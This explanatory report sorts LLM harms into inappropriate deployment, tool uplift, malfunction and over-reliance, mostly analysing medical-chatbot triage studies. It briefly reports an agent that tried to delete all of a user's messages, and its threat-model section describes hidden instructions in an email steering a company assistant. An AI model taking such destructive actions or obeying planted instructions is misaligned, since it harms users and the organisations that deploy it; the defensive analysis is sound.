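# Four Ways Large Language Models Cause Harm: Unsuitable Deployment, Help to Malicious Actors, Malfunction and Over-Reliance

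## Threat models and the people between a language model and a harm

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they are also built into customer-service lines, programming tools and email software. Much of the harm they can do happens in one of four ways: someone gives a model a job it is not fit for, someone who means harm gets useful help from it, the model malfunctions, or people come to depend on it and stop checking its work.

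All four kinds of harm could reach a great many people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that almost a billion use such systems in daily life. These figures rest on evidence from before December 2025, so they are probably low by now. With 700 million users, a fault that affects one user in a million each week affects about 700 people a week. In some countries over half the population uses these systems, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably less than a tenth.

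### Weights, fine-tuning and tools

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and passes them through each layer in turn. The last layer produces a prediction of the next word. The computer then adds a word to the text and repeats the process.

Developers start with nearly random weights, compare the model's predictions with real text, and adjust the weights to bring later predictions closer to it. This stage, called pre-training, uses books, magazine articles and a large part of the public internet. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "four score and seven", after which the most likely next word is "years". A model that can make a vast number of such predictions has absorbed a good deal of what people have written.

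A pretrained model is not much of a product until developers fine-tune it. They train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations, or have reviewers rate its answers and adjust its weights to favour highly rated answers. Building a leading model from scratch costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning an existing one is fairly cheap, so far more organisations can do it.

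Developers also fine-tune models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Trained refusal is one kind of safety feature, which is any part of a system meant to prevent harm. Other safety features are outside the model's weights: filters on inputs and outputs, special handling for users in crisis, monitoring, and sandboxes, which are closed-off environments that keep a program from affecting anything outside them. It therefore helps to distinguish between a model and a system. ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other software, and a failure can start in any of these parts.

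Ordinary software follows rules that its programmers wrote, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, and even its designers cannot fully predict it. A small change in wording may produce a very different answer, and many models may also give a very different answer when the same wording is repeated. Bengio and colleagues call models' abilities "jagged" because a system that does well on graduate-level science questions may fail at something that looks much easier. Good results in tests before release also do not reliably predict performance in real use.

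A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can also act, by way of tools, which are pieces of software that read a calendar, send an email, buy something or run a command on a computer. Rescorla describes a simple one that books meetings:

1. The user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob.
2. A program wrapped around the model sends it the request, together with a list of the available tools.
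3. The model's output names the tool that checks calendars. The wrapper runs that tool and feeds the free times back in.
4. The next output calls for an invitation, and the wrapper creates it.
5. A last output confirms the booking to the user.

The language model in an agent produces only text, but software reads that text and carries out the instructions in it, often without showing the user the steps in between. An error that would have been a wrong sentence in a chatbot can therefore become a wrong action in an agent. Rescorla cites a Meta employee working on AI safety whose agent tried to delete all her messages. The European Commission points out that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent", and people use the word for quite different products.

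### From provider to affected person

A hypothetical power company wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about bills. It pays an AI developer for access to a model and adds its own instructions, its tariffs and a link to its customer accounts. A woman asks the assistant when her elderly father's overdue bill has to be paid, and it gives her a date that is a week too late. She relies on that date, and the company cuts off her father's electricity before she pays.

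The AI developer is the provider, which makes the model available. The power company is the deployer, which puts the model to work in a product or an organisation. The daughter is the user, who operates it. Her father is the affected person, who bears the consequences and may never learn that a language model was involved. The user and the affected person are often the same individual, but they are different people in many of the most worrying cases, such as those affecting patients, applicants or people named in a report.

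Real chains can have more links. For example, a specialist software firm might stand between the developer and the power company. EU law calls such a firm a downstream provider, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's table of AI Act terms defines as one that builds a model into a system, whether or not the model is its own. One organization can also have more than one legal role. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "provider" covers a body that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer is a body that uses a system under its authority. A power company that puts its own brand on the assistant could well be both. The plain senses above are enough to trace a harm along the chain, though a court would need the legal definitions.

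Knowledge and control lie with different parties in this chain. The provider knows the most about the model but nothing about the father. The power company knows its customers and its disconnection rules, but it may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model, because little of this information is public for most advanced systems. The daughter sees one confidently worded sentence and has no easy way to tell that it is wrong.

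How much control a provider keeps over a model depends on how it was released. A closed model runs only on computers the provider controls, and customers reach it through a chat window or a programming interface, so the provider can monitor use, change the model or withdraw it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them, and the provider cannot recall them. According to Rescorla, all of the most capable models were closed as of July 2026. The best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, had historically trailed by around six months to a year, though some recent releases came close on certain tasks.

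### What security engineers mean by a threat model

Computer security has an established way of thinking through such chains before anything goes wrong. Rescorla describes a threat model as an account of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective. An older definition, from RFC 3552, an Internet engineering document from 2003, covers only what an attacker could use against a resource. It is quoted in *definitions?* (2019), a message to an Internet standards mailing list. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers defence as well as attack. Together, these definitions give a threat model four parts: an adversary, an asset worth protecting, a route to it and a defence.

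For the power company, the asset might be its customer records, and the adversary might be a man who wants his former partner's new address. He could word a request so that the assistant fails to follow its instructions. He could also hide instructions in an email to the company, which the assistant would process along with the company's other email.

GTKlondike's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* analyzes a generic application of this kind as a cybersecurity consultant would. It diagrams the application and marks the trust boundaries, the lines where parties with different authority meet. Three boundaries separate the model from the outside world, from the functions it can call, and from private data. The main lesson is to distrust the model's output as much as the user's input, because an outsider who controls the input can often steer the output. The paper also advises checking access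 in the database, because the model cannot enforce who may see what. If the company follows that advice, the man's request fails however he words it.

GTKlondike's list of seven vulnerabilities deliberately leaves out made-up facts, on the grounds that a language model works by predicting likely words, so invented answers are a known limitation that security staff should plan around. That is reasonable for a review of an application's security, but it means the list doesn't cover the father, who lost his electricity even though nobody attacked anything and the records stayed private.

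Security guidance partly covers him. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) lists four types of threat source: hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment or software, and disasters or accidents outside an organisation's control. A threat therefore need not have an adversary. The guide gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could be the result of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. But it still defines a threat in terms of unauthorised access to information, its destruction, disclosure or alteration, or the denial of a service. It is hard to fit any of those to a case where a website that is running normally gives a wrong date to a customer who has every right to ask.

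W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) defines a threat more broadly, as anything that may happen and could have an adverse effect. This includes mistakes in deployment and effects on people who never use the system. The guide is a draft from the Security Interest Group of the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that writes technical standards for the Web. The consortium itself has not endorsed it, so it carries less authority than the W3C name suggests. The group recommends asking who is harmed when something goes wrong, which in the power company's case means asking about the father.

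For language models, a threat model is more useful when defined broadly, as an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, whom it could affect, the steps that would lead to it, and where somebody could interrupt those steps. An adversary is one possible cause.

### Four categories, only one with an adversary

Rescorla follows a common convention and divides the subject into "safety", where nobody is malicious, and "security", where someone is. The line is a little blurred in practice, partly because systems sometimes refuse harmless requests, which teaches honest users to get around refusals with tricks of their own. The larger problem is that "safety" then covers a company that chose the wrong tool, a tool that broke and a clerk who stopped checking its output. This report uses four categories because these cases need quite different remedies.

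*Inappropriate deployment* means using a model, without intending harm, for a task, population or setting that nobody has shown it to be fit for. The power company would do this if it let its billing assistant advise customers who depend on home oxygen machines about how to get through a power cut.

*Tool uplift* is how much more a malicious actor can achieve with a model than with the next best means. A fraudster who used to send clumsy final payment demands in a company's name, and now uses a model to send fluent ones in ten languages, has gained some uplift. The amount depends on how well he could have done with a stolen template and a translation website. Many writers call this kind of use "misuse", but "malicious use" is less ambiguous because researchers who study how people work with automation have long used "misuse" to mean relying on it too much.

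*Malfunction* is a system's failure to behave as its makers specified, including the failure of a safety feature. Suppose the makers of an assistant set it up to refer anyone who reports a fallen power line to the emergency number, but it answers one such report with information about electricity tariffs.

*Over-reliance* is accepting or depending on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. The company's system now draws up the list of homes to disconnect, and a back-office clerk signs it off. After some months without a mistake, she signs it without opening the accounts.

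This is a working division that no standards body has adopted. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The division is practical because each category has its own cause and its own point at which somebody can step in. Over-reliance grows in the working habits of the people meant to check the output, so testing the model alone will not find it, and a manager who sets the clerk's workload may have more influence on it than the AI developer. The people who build a system can test it for malfunctions and repair it, and because testing will miss some failures, they can also limit what the system can affect. A provider can refuse a malicious actor's requests or shut their account, at least while the model is closed, but beyond that the defence falls to the intended victims, their banks and their email services.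 Inappropriate deployment can be stopped earliest, because the power company decides what its assistant is for and can test it on that job, or drop the idea, before any customer uses it.

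## Inappropriate deployment: clinical use of models not shown fit for it

The power company could test its billing assistant before any customer relied on it, but in medicine that step often never happens, because patients turn to general chatbots for medical purposes on their own. OpenAI counted more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT health questions in January 2026, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). In the United States, 27% of adults have used AI for questions about their physical health, according to a poll cited in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), a chapter from the health research organisation KFF.

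### Validation, intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Inappropriate deployment is the use of a model without validation, meaning good evidence that it does the job well enough for the people and circumstances involved. The model works as its makers built it, and no user is acting maliciously.

A chatbot that nobody has tested on chest pain might turn out to be excellent at assessing it, but a hospital that relies on it before finding out takes a risk on its patients' behalf. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI tend to assume a system works and go straight to whether its use is fair or ethical, although many deployed systems have failed at their basic job. They want policy to treat whether a system works as an open question, as consumer protection law does for other products.

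Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that could result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Such misuse need not be malicious. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

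A disclaimer therefore does not settle much. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can draw on a user's medical records, and described it as being for "support, not diagnosis". Its launch material also described a feature meant to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Because the Act's definition counts promotional statements, a regulator could reasonably read that as an intention to do triage, or sorting patients by how urgently they need care. OpenAI did not yet offer the product in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, a news report for British doctors, so the question was hypothetical at the time. But even if a regulator accepted the disclaimer, it is easy to foresee people asking a health chatbot late at night whether to go to hospital.

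Some unsuitable uses are harder to foresee. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt, sodium chloride, was bad for him and wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online for three months. Bromide, once a common sedative, is toxic when it builds up in the body. The man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He then began to hallucinate and tried to leave, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal range of about 1 to 7. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

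The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what it answered. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, as a doctor almost certainly would have. Bromide does replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the answer was chemically reasonable, but it was terrible dietary advice. If the man had only felt strange for a while and gone back to salt, there would be no record of the case.

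Cases like this show that harm is possible, but they reveal little about how common it is or why it happens. A model that does well in tests may still fail patients because its scores don't carry over to ordinary use, users leave out important information, the patients differ from those in the tests, or no human is available to help when its answer is wrong.

### Models alone and people using them

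*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is relevant to the first two of these problems. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as pneumonia and gallstones, and revised them until they agreed on which of five options was right, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a sensible person should consider in each scenario.

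The researchers then recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), with no limit on messages. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

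When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

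In this trial, access to a chatbot was no better than an ordinary web search for deciding what to do, and it was worse for working out what might be wrong. The comparison of 95% with 35% needs care because the 95% credits a model for naming any one relevant condition. The models alone were wrong more than 40% of the time about whether and where to get care, the decision that matters most to a patient, so even a perfect conversation with one of them would have left many people with the wrong plan.

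### From a headache to a decision

One of the ten scenarios describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill quickly. Its best-known sign is a sudden, extremely severe headache. This case shows where information was lost in the trial.

When a model works alone, it receives the whole scenario as the doctors wrote it and the exact question to answer. A participant receives the same scenario, including lifestyle and medical history details irrelevant to the emergency, and has to decide what to type. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of a model and a scenario, and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The user added more symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes in response to a question from the model, but never did in the other nine.

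The next problem is that the model's advice can depend on her wording. Two participants described the haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean gave a similar account of the case in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a public radio report, though there the bad advice was to take aspirin and stay home. He said the participant who received the right advice had written of "the worst headache I've ever had". Doctors learn to ask about that, but a person with no medical training has no reason to know how much it matters.

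If the model does mention a haemorrhage, it will probably mention something else as well, since the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were right. For a headache, the other suggestion might be migraine, which is far more common and much less frightening. The participant then has to choose between them, which is the judgement she wanted help with. Participants ended up listing 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

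Finally, she chooses what to do from five options. Across all groups, 43.0% of these choices were correct, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The trial's figures show roughly how much is lost at each step. Out of 100 scenarios, the models alone would name a relevant condition in about 95. In conversation with a participant they named one in about 69, averaged across the three models, and participants put one in their final answer in fewer than 35. So about 26 cases in 100 are lost when participants pass information to the model, and at least 34 more between the model's replies and the participant's final answer. These figures are approximate, because some participants may have thought of a condition that the model never mentioned. But they suggest that teaching a chatbot to ask better questions, the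 obvious remedy, would fix less than half of the problem. The chatbot would also need to make clear which of its suggestions matters and what to do about it.

A chatbot's tone does little to help users tell good suggestions from bad ones. One participant in the Oxford trial justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in their answers to 112 psychiatric cases. They rated it "high" for 95.6% of the answers, including all 23 that classed an emergency as less urgent.

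Developers often test medical models on exam questions or simulated patients, and Bean and colleagues checked whether either test would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions that matched the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The simulated patients, which were language models playing the participants, also did better than real people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. Real people's results varied far more, and the simulations only weakly predicted them.

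These results may not apply directly to today's chatbots. The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones ask more follow-up questions and would probably score higher when tested without users. OpenAI told the radio reporters that it had since corrected some of the problems in the version used in the trial. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, and people who are ill and afraid might describe theirs more or less carefully. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical tests, but they think it unclear whether users would benefit. I think they are right and that only another trial with people could settle the question.

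### How often chatbots miss emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer product without human users. The researchers, at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with test results as well. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played the problem down, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 in all. For each variant, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

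The headline result was that ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies too low. That figure is correct, but it represents 33 of 64 answers about just two medical situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. The results show that it can miss emergencies that are still developing, when the patient can still talk and the danger lies in what happens over the next few hours, but not that it misses half of all emergencies.

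The explanations that came with the wrong answers support this reading. In one explanation for the asthma case, the model correctly described the slightly raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but still wrongly recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care, telling 64.8% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. Reassurance from friends or family made a difference only in borderline cases, where it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. A banner for a suicide crisis line appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, but this is a malfunction rather than an inappropriate deployment and needs a different remedy.

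OpenAI objected to the design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations where it can ask for more information, while the researchers required one answer to one message. It added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the product before a wider release. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because their cases were clearly written, while real patients leave out symptoms.

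Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this dispute in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They used other leading models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. In one experiment, they kept an asthma case the same and changed only how the model had to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 did so in 4 and 25 attempts, respectively. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

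The same researchers also ran the original Mount Sinai cases through six models, and those results were less clearly in OpenAI's favor. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original format and 50% in free text. All the free-text errors were recommendations for same-day care, which the scoring counted as one step short of the emergency department. Many free-text answers also depended on a check by the patient, along the lines of "go now if you can't finish a sentence". Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the measured error rate depends on the answer format and on how researchers turn prose into a score.

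The preprint weakens the 52% figure without showing that ChatGPT Health is safe. Every case was a single message, so it doesn't test conversations either. Advice that depends on what the patient checks is only as reliable as the patient's checking, and the Oxford trial gives little reason to trust that. Real conversations didn't help in that trial, though the models were older. Nobody in this dispute has yet tested ChatGPT Health with real people and follow-up questions.

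Tests of newer models give lower rates, at least for breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5, on questions about these problems. The tests compared in the table use different cases and scoring, so their results show how much the rate depends on the test and can't be used to rank the products.

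| Test | System | Answers | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis | ChatGPT Health | 64 | 52% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 128 | 0% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original wording, forced letter | Six other models | 48 | 17% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, patient's wording, free text | Six other models | 48 | 50% |
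| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, patient's wording, forced letter | Six other models | 48 | 21% |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, high-risk breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 | 8% |
| The same high-risk breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 16% |
| The same high-risk breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 50 | 22% |

Even at the best rate for breathing problems, 8%, four of 50 high-risk answers were not urgent enough. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the person would otherwise have done, which none of these tests measured.

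### Questions built to mislead, and ECRI's ranking

Many health questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe or a diet cures cancer, are not about symptoms. In *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested how five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek) answer such questions. They asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five areas where misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts in each area judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026).

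According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers wrote the questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation or harmful advice. This method is useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting figure of half is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary question gets a bad answer. The chatbots also did better on closed questions than on open ones, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, and open questions are probably closer to how worried people write. The test took place in February 2025, more than a year before publication, and the models' makers have since replaced them. The test does show that a leading question could get a bad answer from widely used chatbots, and people who have already met misinformation tend to ask leading questions.

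ECRI, an American non-profit that tests medical equipment, publishes a yearly list of the ten most significant health technology hazards. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* announced the 2026 list, which puts this misuse first, above sudden loss of access to electronic records and fake medical products. By "misuse" ECRI means relying on tools that nobody has validated for health care, not malicious use. In one of its tests, staff asked a chatbot whether they could place an electrosurgical return electrode, the pad that carries current safely out of the body during some operations, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which could burn a patient.

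The ranking is an expert judgement based on incident investigations, reporting databases and ECRI's own testing, so chatbots did not necessarily injure more people in 2026 than the other hazards on the list. AI risks also topped the previous year's list, and weak governance of AI in medical technology came fifth in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. ECRI left out chatbots built for health care, such as ChatGPT Health, according to Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking therefore covers general chatbots that people have turned to medical use, which is the plainest form of inappropriate deployment.

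### Patients and places outside the tests

A model can pass a good test and still fail when it is used with different patients. In one conversation in the Oxford trial, for example, a model recommended that a UK participant call an incomplete American phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Neither would have reached an ambulance in Britain. The advice to call for help may have been sound, but someone in a real emergency could have lost minutes trying those numbers.

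Differences in how well a model works for different groups of patients can do more damage because nobody notices them. KFF describes a commercial algorithm, not a language model, that US health systems used to decide which patients needed extra care. It gave Black patients the same risk scores as white patients who were less sick. The algorithm used past spending on care to measure need, and less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with similar conditions. Testing how well it predicted spending would not have revealed this problem.

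Ramaswamy and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in ChatGPT Health and found no significant one by race or sex, but their data were too limited to rule one out. For emergencies and other clear cases, the gap between Black and white patients could have been from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 against them. The patients were all invented and described their symptoms in clear English. The study provides no evidence about people writing in a second language, or about children.

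The main reason people ask a chatbot about their health is that no clinician is available, which also makes a wrong answer more dangerous. About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to the OpenAI figures in Medical Economics, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. If a chatbot gives bad advice to a patient in a ward, a nurse may catch the mistake, but at home at night there may be nobody to do so.

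### When a chatbot is better than the alternative

That second point is the basis of the best argument for medical chatbots. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told the radio reporters that the advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a relative's. Care is expensive and hard to get in much of the world. Fortune (2026) expects more Americans to turn to ChatGPT as health insurance subsidies expire and people lose their coverage. These people may not be able to see a doctor instead.

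The Oxford trial doesn't refute Wachter's claim, because its control group had the internet, which in the UK includes a free and trustworthy public health website. A person who has no such site in her own language might gain far more from a chatbot than the British participants did. But no study described here compares a chatbot with nothing among people who can't get care, so the claim is plausible but untested. It is also weaker for some questions than for others. Sending someone to a distant doctor for a sore throat could cost a day's wages, while telling someone with worsening asthma to wait two days could be fatal.

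Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard who studies these tools, discourages people from using AI to decide whether something is an emergency, but recommends it for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards. This distinction is sensible because, in both recommended uses, a clinician is already involved and has a chance to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

The evidence is better when a clinic builds the tool into its own work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a system used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. It ran on an OpenAI model inside the clinics' electronic records. It checked a clinician's notes at set points during a visit and mostly interrupted only when it found a possible mistake. The clinician always made the final decision. The study compared clinicians with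 and without access to the system over 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This design avoids most of the losses in the headache case. A trained person examines the patient and writes down what matters, so the model doesn't depend on a layperson's choice of words. The model comments while the decision is still open, to someone who can judge the comment. Penda also had to work to get its staff to use the system, and the researchers think this effort was necessary for the result.

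The study has limits. OpenAI took part in the research and had an interest in the outcome. Fewer errors on paper do not necessarily mean healthier patients, and patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. The system worked with Penda's records and clinicians, so another clinic would need to test it before expecting the same benefit. Clinicians can also defer to a model that is wrong, so they are a safeguard only while they keep judging its suggestions for themselves.

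Tools for doctors may also handle emergencies more cautiously. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether OpenEvidence, a reference chatbot that roughly half of American doctors use according to KFF, would fail in the way ChatGPT Health had. The chatbot leaned towards caution. That suits doctors, who can overrule an overcautious suggestion in seconds, but a needless trip to the emergency department can be a serious harm to a patient without insurance.

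### Ways to prevent the harm

The most useful step is to test a system with the people who will use it. Bean and colleagues recommend doing this before any public release in health care, starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions if the results are good. Such testing isn't prohibitively expensive. Payments to the 1,298 participants in their trial came to about £2,900, although the researchers' time will have cost far more. Tests without users are still useful because they are quick enough to repeat with every new version of a model. They should use several question and answer formats, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues advise, since the choice of format can make the same model look excellent or dangerous.

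Limits on use vary in strength. A staged release, such as OpenAI's early restriction of ChatGPT Health to a small group, limits how many people a mistake can reach. A line in the terms of use does much less. OpenAI revised its usage policies on medical advice in November 2025, and a spokesperson said that ChatGPT had "never been a substitute for professional legal or medical advice". But two months later, 40 million people a day were asking it about their health. ECRI advises users to check what a chatbot tells them with a knowledgeable source. That is good advice for a nurse but of little use to a patient who turned to the chatbot because she has no such source. ECRI's more practical advice to health systems is to set up a committee to govern AI tools, train clinicians to use them and audit the tools regularly.

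A system also needs a way to get the patient to a person. The weakest way is to end every answer by telling the user to consult a doctor. People learn to ignore this advice, which is the same for a cold as for a brain haemorrhage. A better system would first ask a few fixed questions about danger signs, and put urgent advice at the top if any answer is worrying. A health service could go further and connect the user to a nurse who can see the conversation, so the patient doesn't have to start again. This takes money and staff, and works only where nurses are available. But it directly addresses the largest loss in the Oxford trial, because the user no longer has to pick the important suggestion out of a list.

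Regulators can require some of this, but their rules were written mostly for products sold as medical tools. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slightly eased its guidance on this exemption, saying that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. But whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, so a company that calls its chatbot a general assistant has a good argument that the chatbot isn't one.

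The FDA is also paying more attention to how devices perform after it authorises them. In December 2026 ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the agency to track AI-enabled medical devices in American hospitals, using 12 months of data, and to publish the results. The agency has authorised more than 1,600 such devices, and ECRI's president said that a device that does well in studies before its release can behave differently in other hospitals and with other patients. The project covers only authorised devices, so it will not track the general chatbots that ECRI ranked as the year's top hazard.

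Centrum.cz's *Dvě třetiny českých nemocnic používají AI. Vědci varují před riziky*, a Czech news article, describes a joint report in which two bodies of European academies, EASAC and FEAM, call for a more uniform standard, based on the premise that AI has to pass the same test as any other medical tool. Its makers would have to demonstrate the benefits and understand the risks, and someone would have to keep checking it in use. This standard is easy to apply to a scanner that a hospital buys, but much harder to apply to a chatbot that a patient already has on her phone, because no hospital chose it and no doctor prescribed it. In that case, only the provider can test the product before people rely on it, and the provider also has the usage data that would show whether they do.

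## Tool uplift: what a model adds to a malicious actor

A chatbot that helps a criminal may be working exactly as intended, because the harmful aim comes from the user. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about far larger catastrophes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* This kind of harm therefore differs from a chatbot's failure at its job, such as telling someone with worsening asthma to wait two days. Greater accuracy would help patients, but it also makes a model more useful to criminals.

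Uplift is measured against the actor's next best means, so the same help can give one person very little uplift and another a great deal. Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot how a certain type of lock works. If he could have learned the same thing from a library book in an evening, the model has saved him only an evening, so the uplift is small. If no book covers the lock and he knows no locksmith, the uplift could be large. Nobody could tell these cases apart by reading the conversation, because they differ only in what the burglar would otherwise have done.

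### Cost, skill, scale and labour

A model can save a malicious actor time or money, supply a skill he lacks, let him repeat a job many more times, or do part of the work itself. These effects often come together. A fraudster who uses a model to write payment demands in ten languages can write in about nine that he doesn't know, spends less time on each message, and can therefore write to more people. When the model runs as an agent, a person may do little more than choose a target and approve the results. Without the agent, his next best option is probably to hire other people, which costs much more than a web search.

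A novice has more skill to gain from a model than an expert does, but is less able to gain it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts can ask precise questions and judge the answers, while novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The people in the Oxford trial who described their headaches badly had much the same problem. An expert already has the skill, so a model mostly saves him time, which lets him work at a larger scale.

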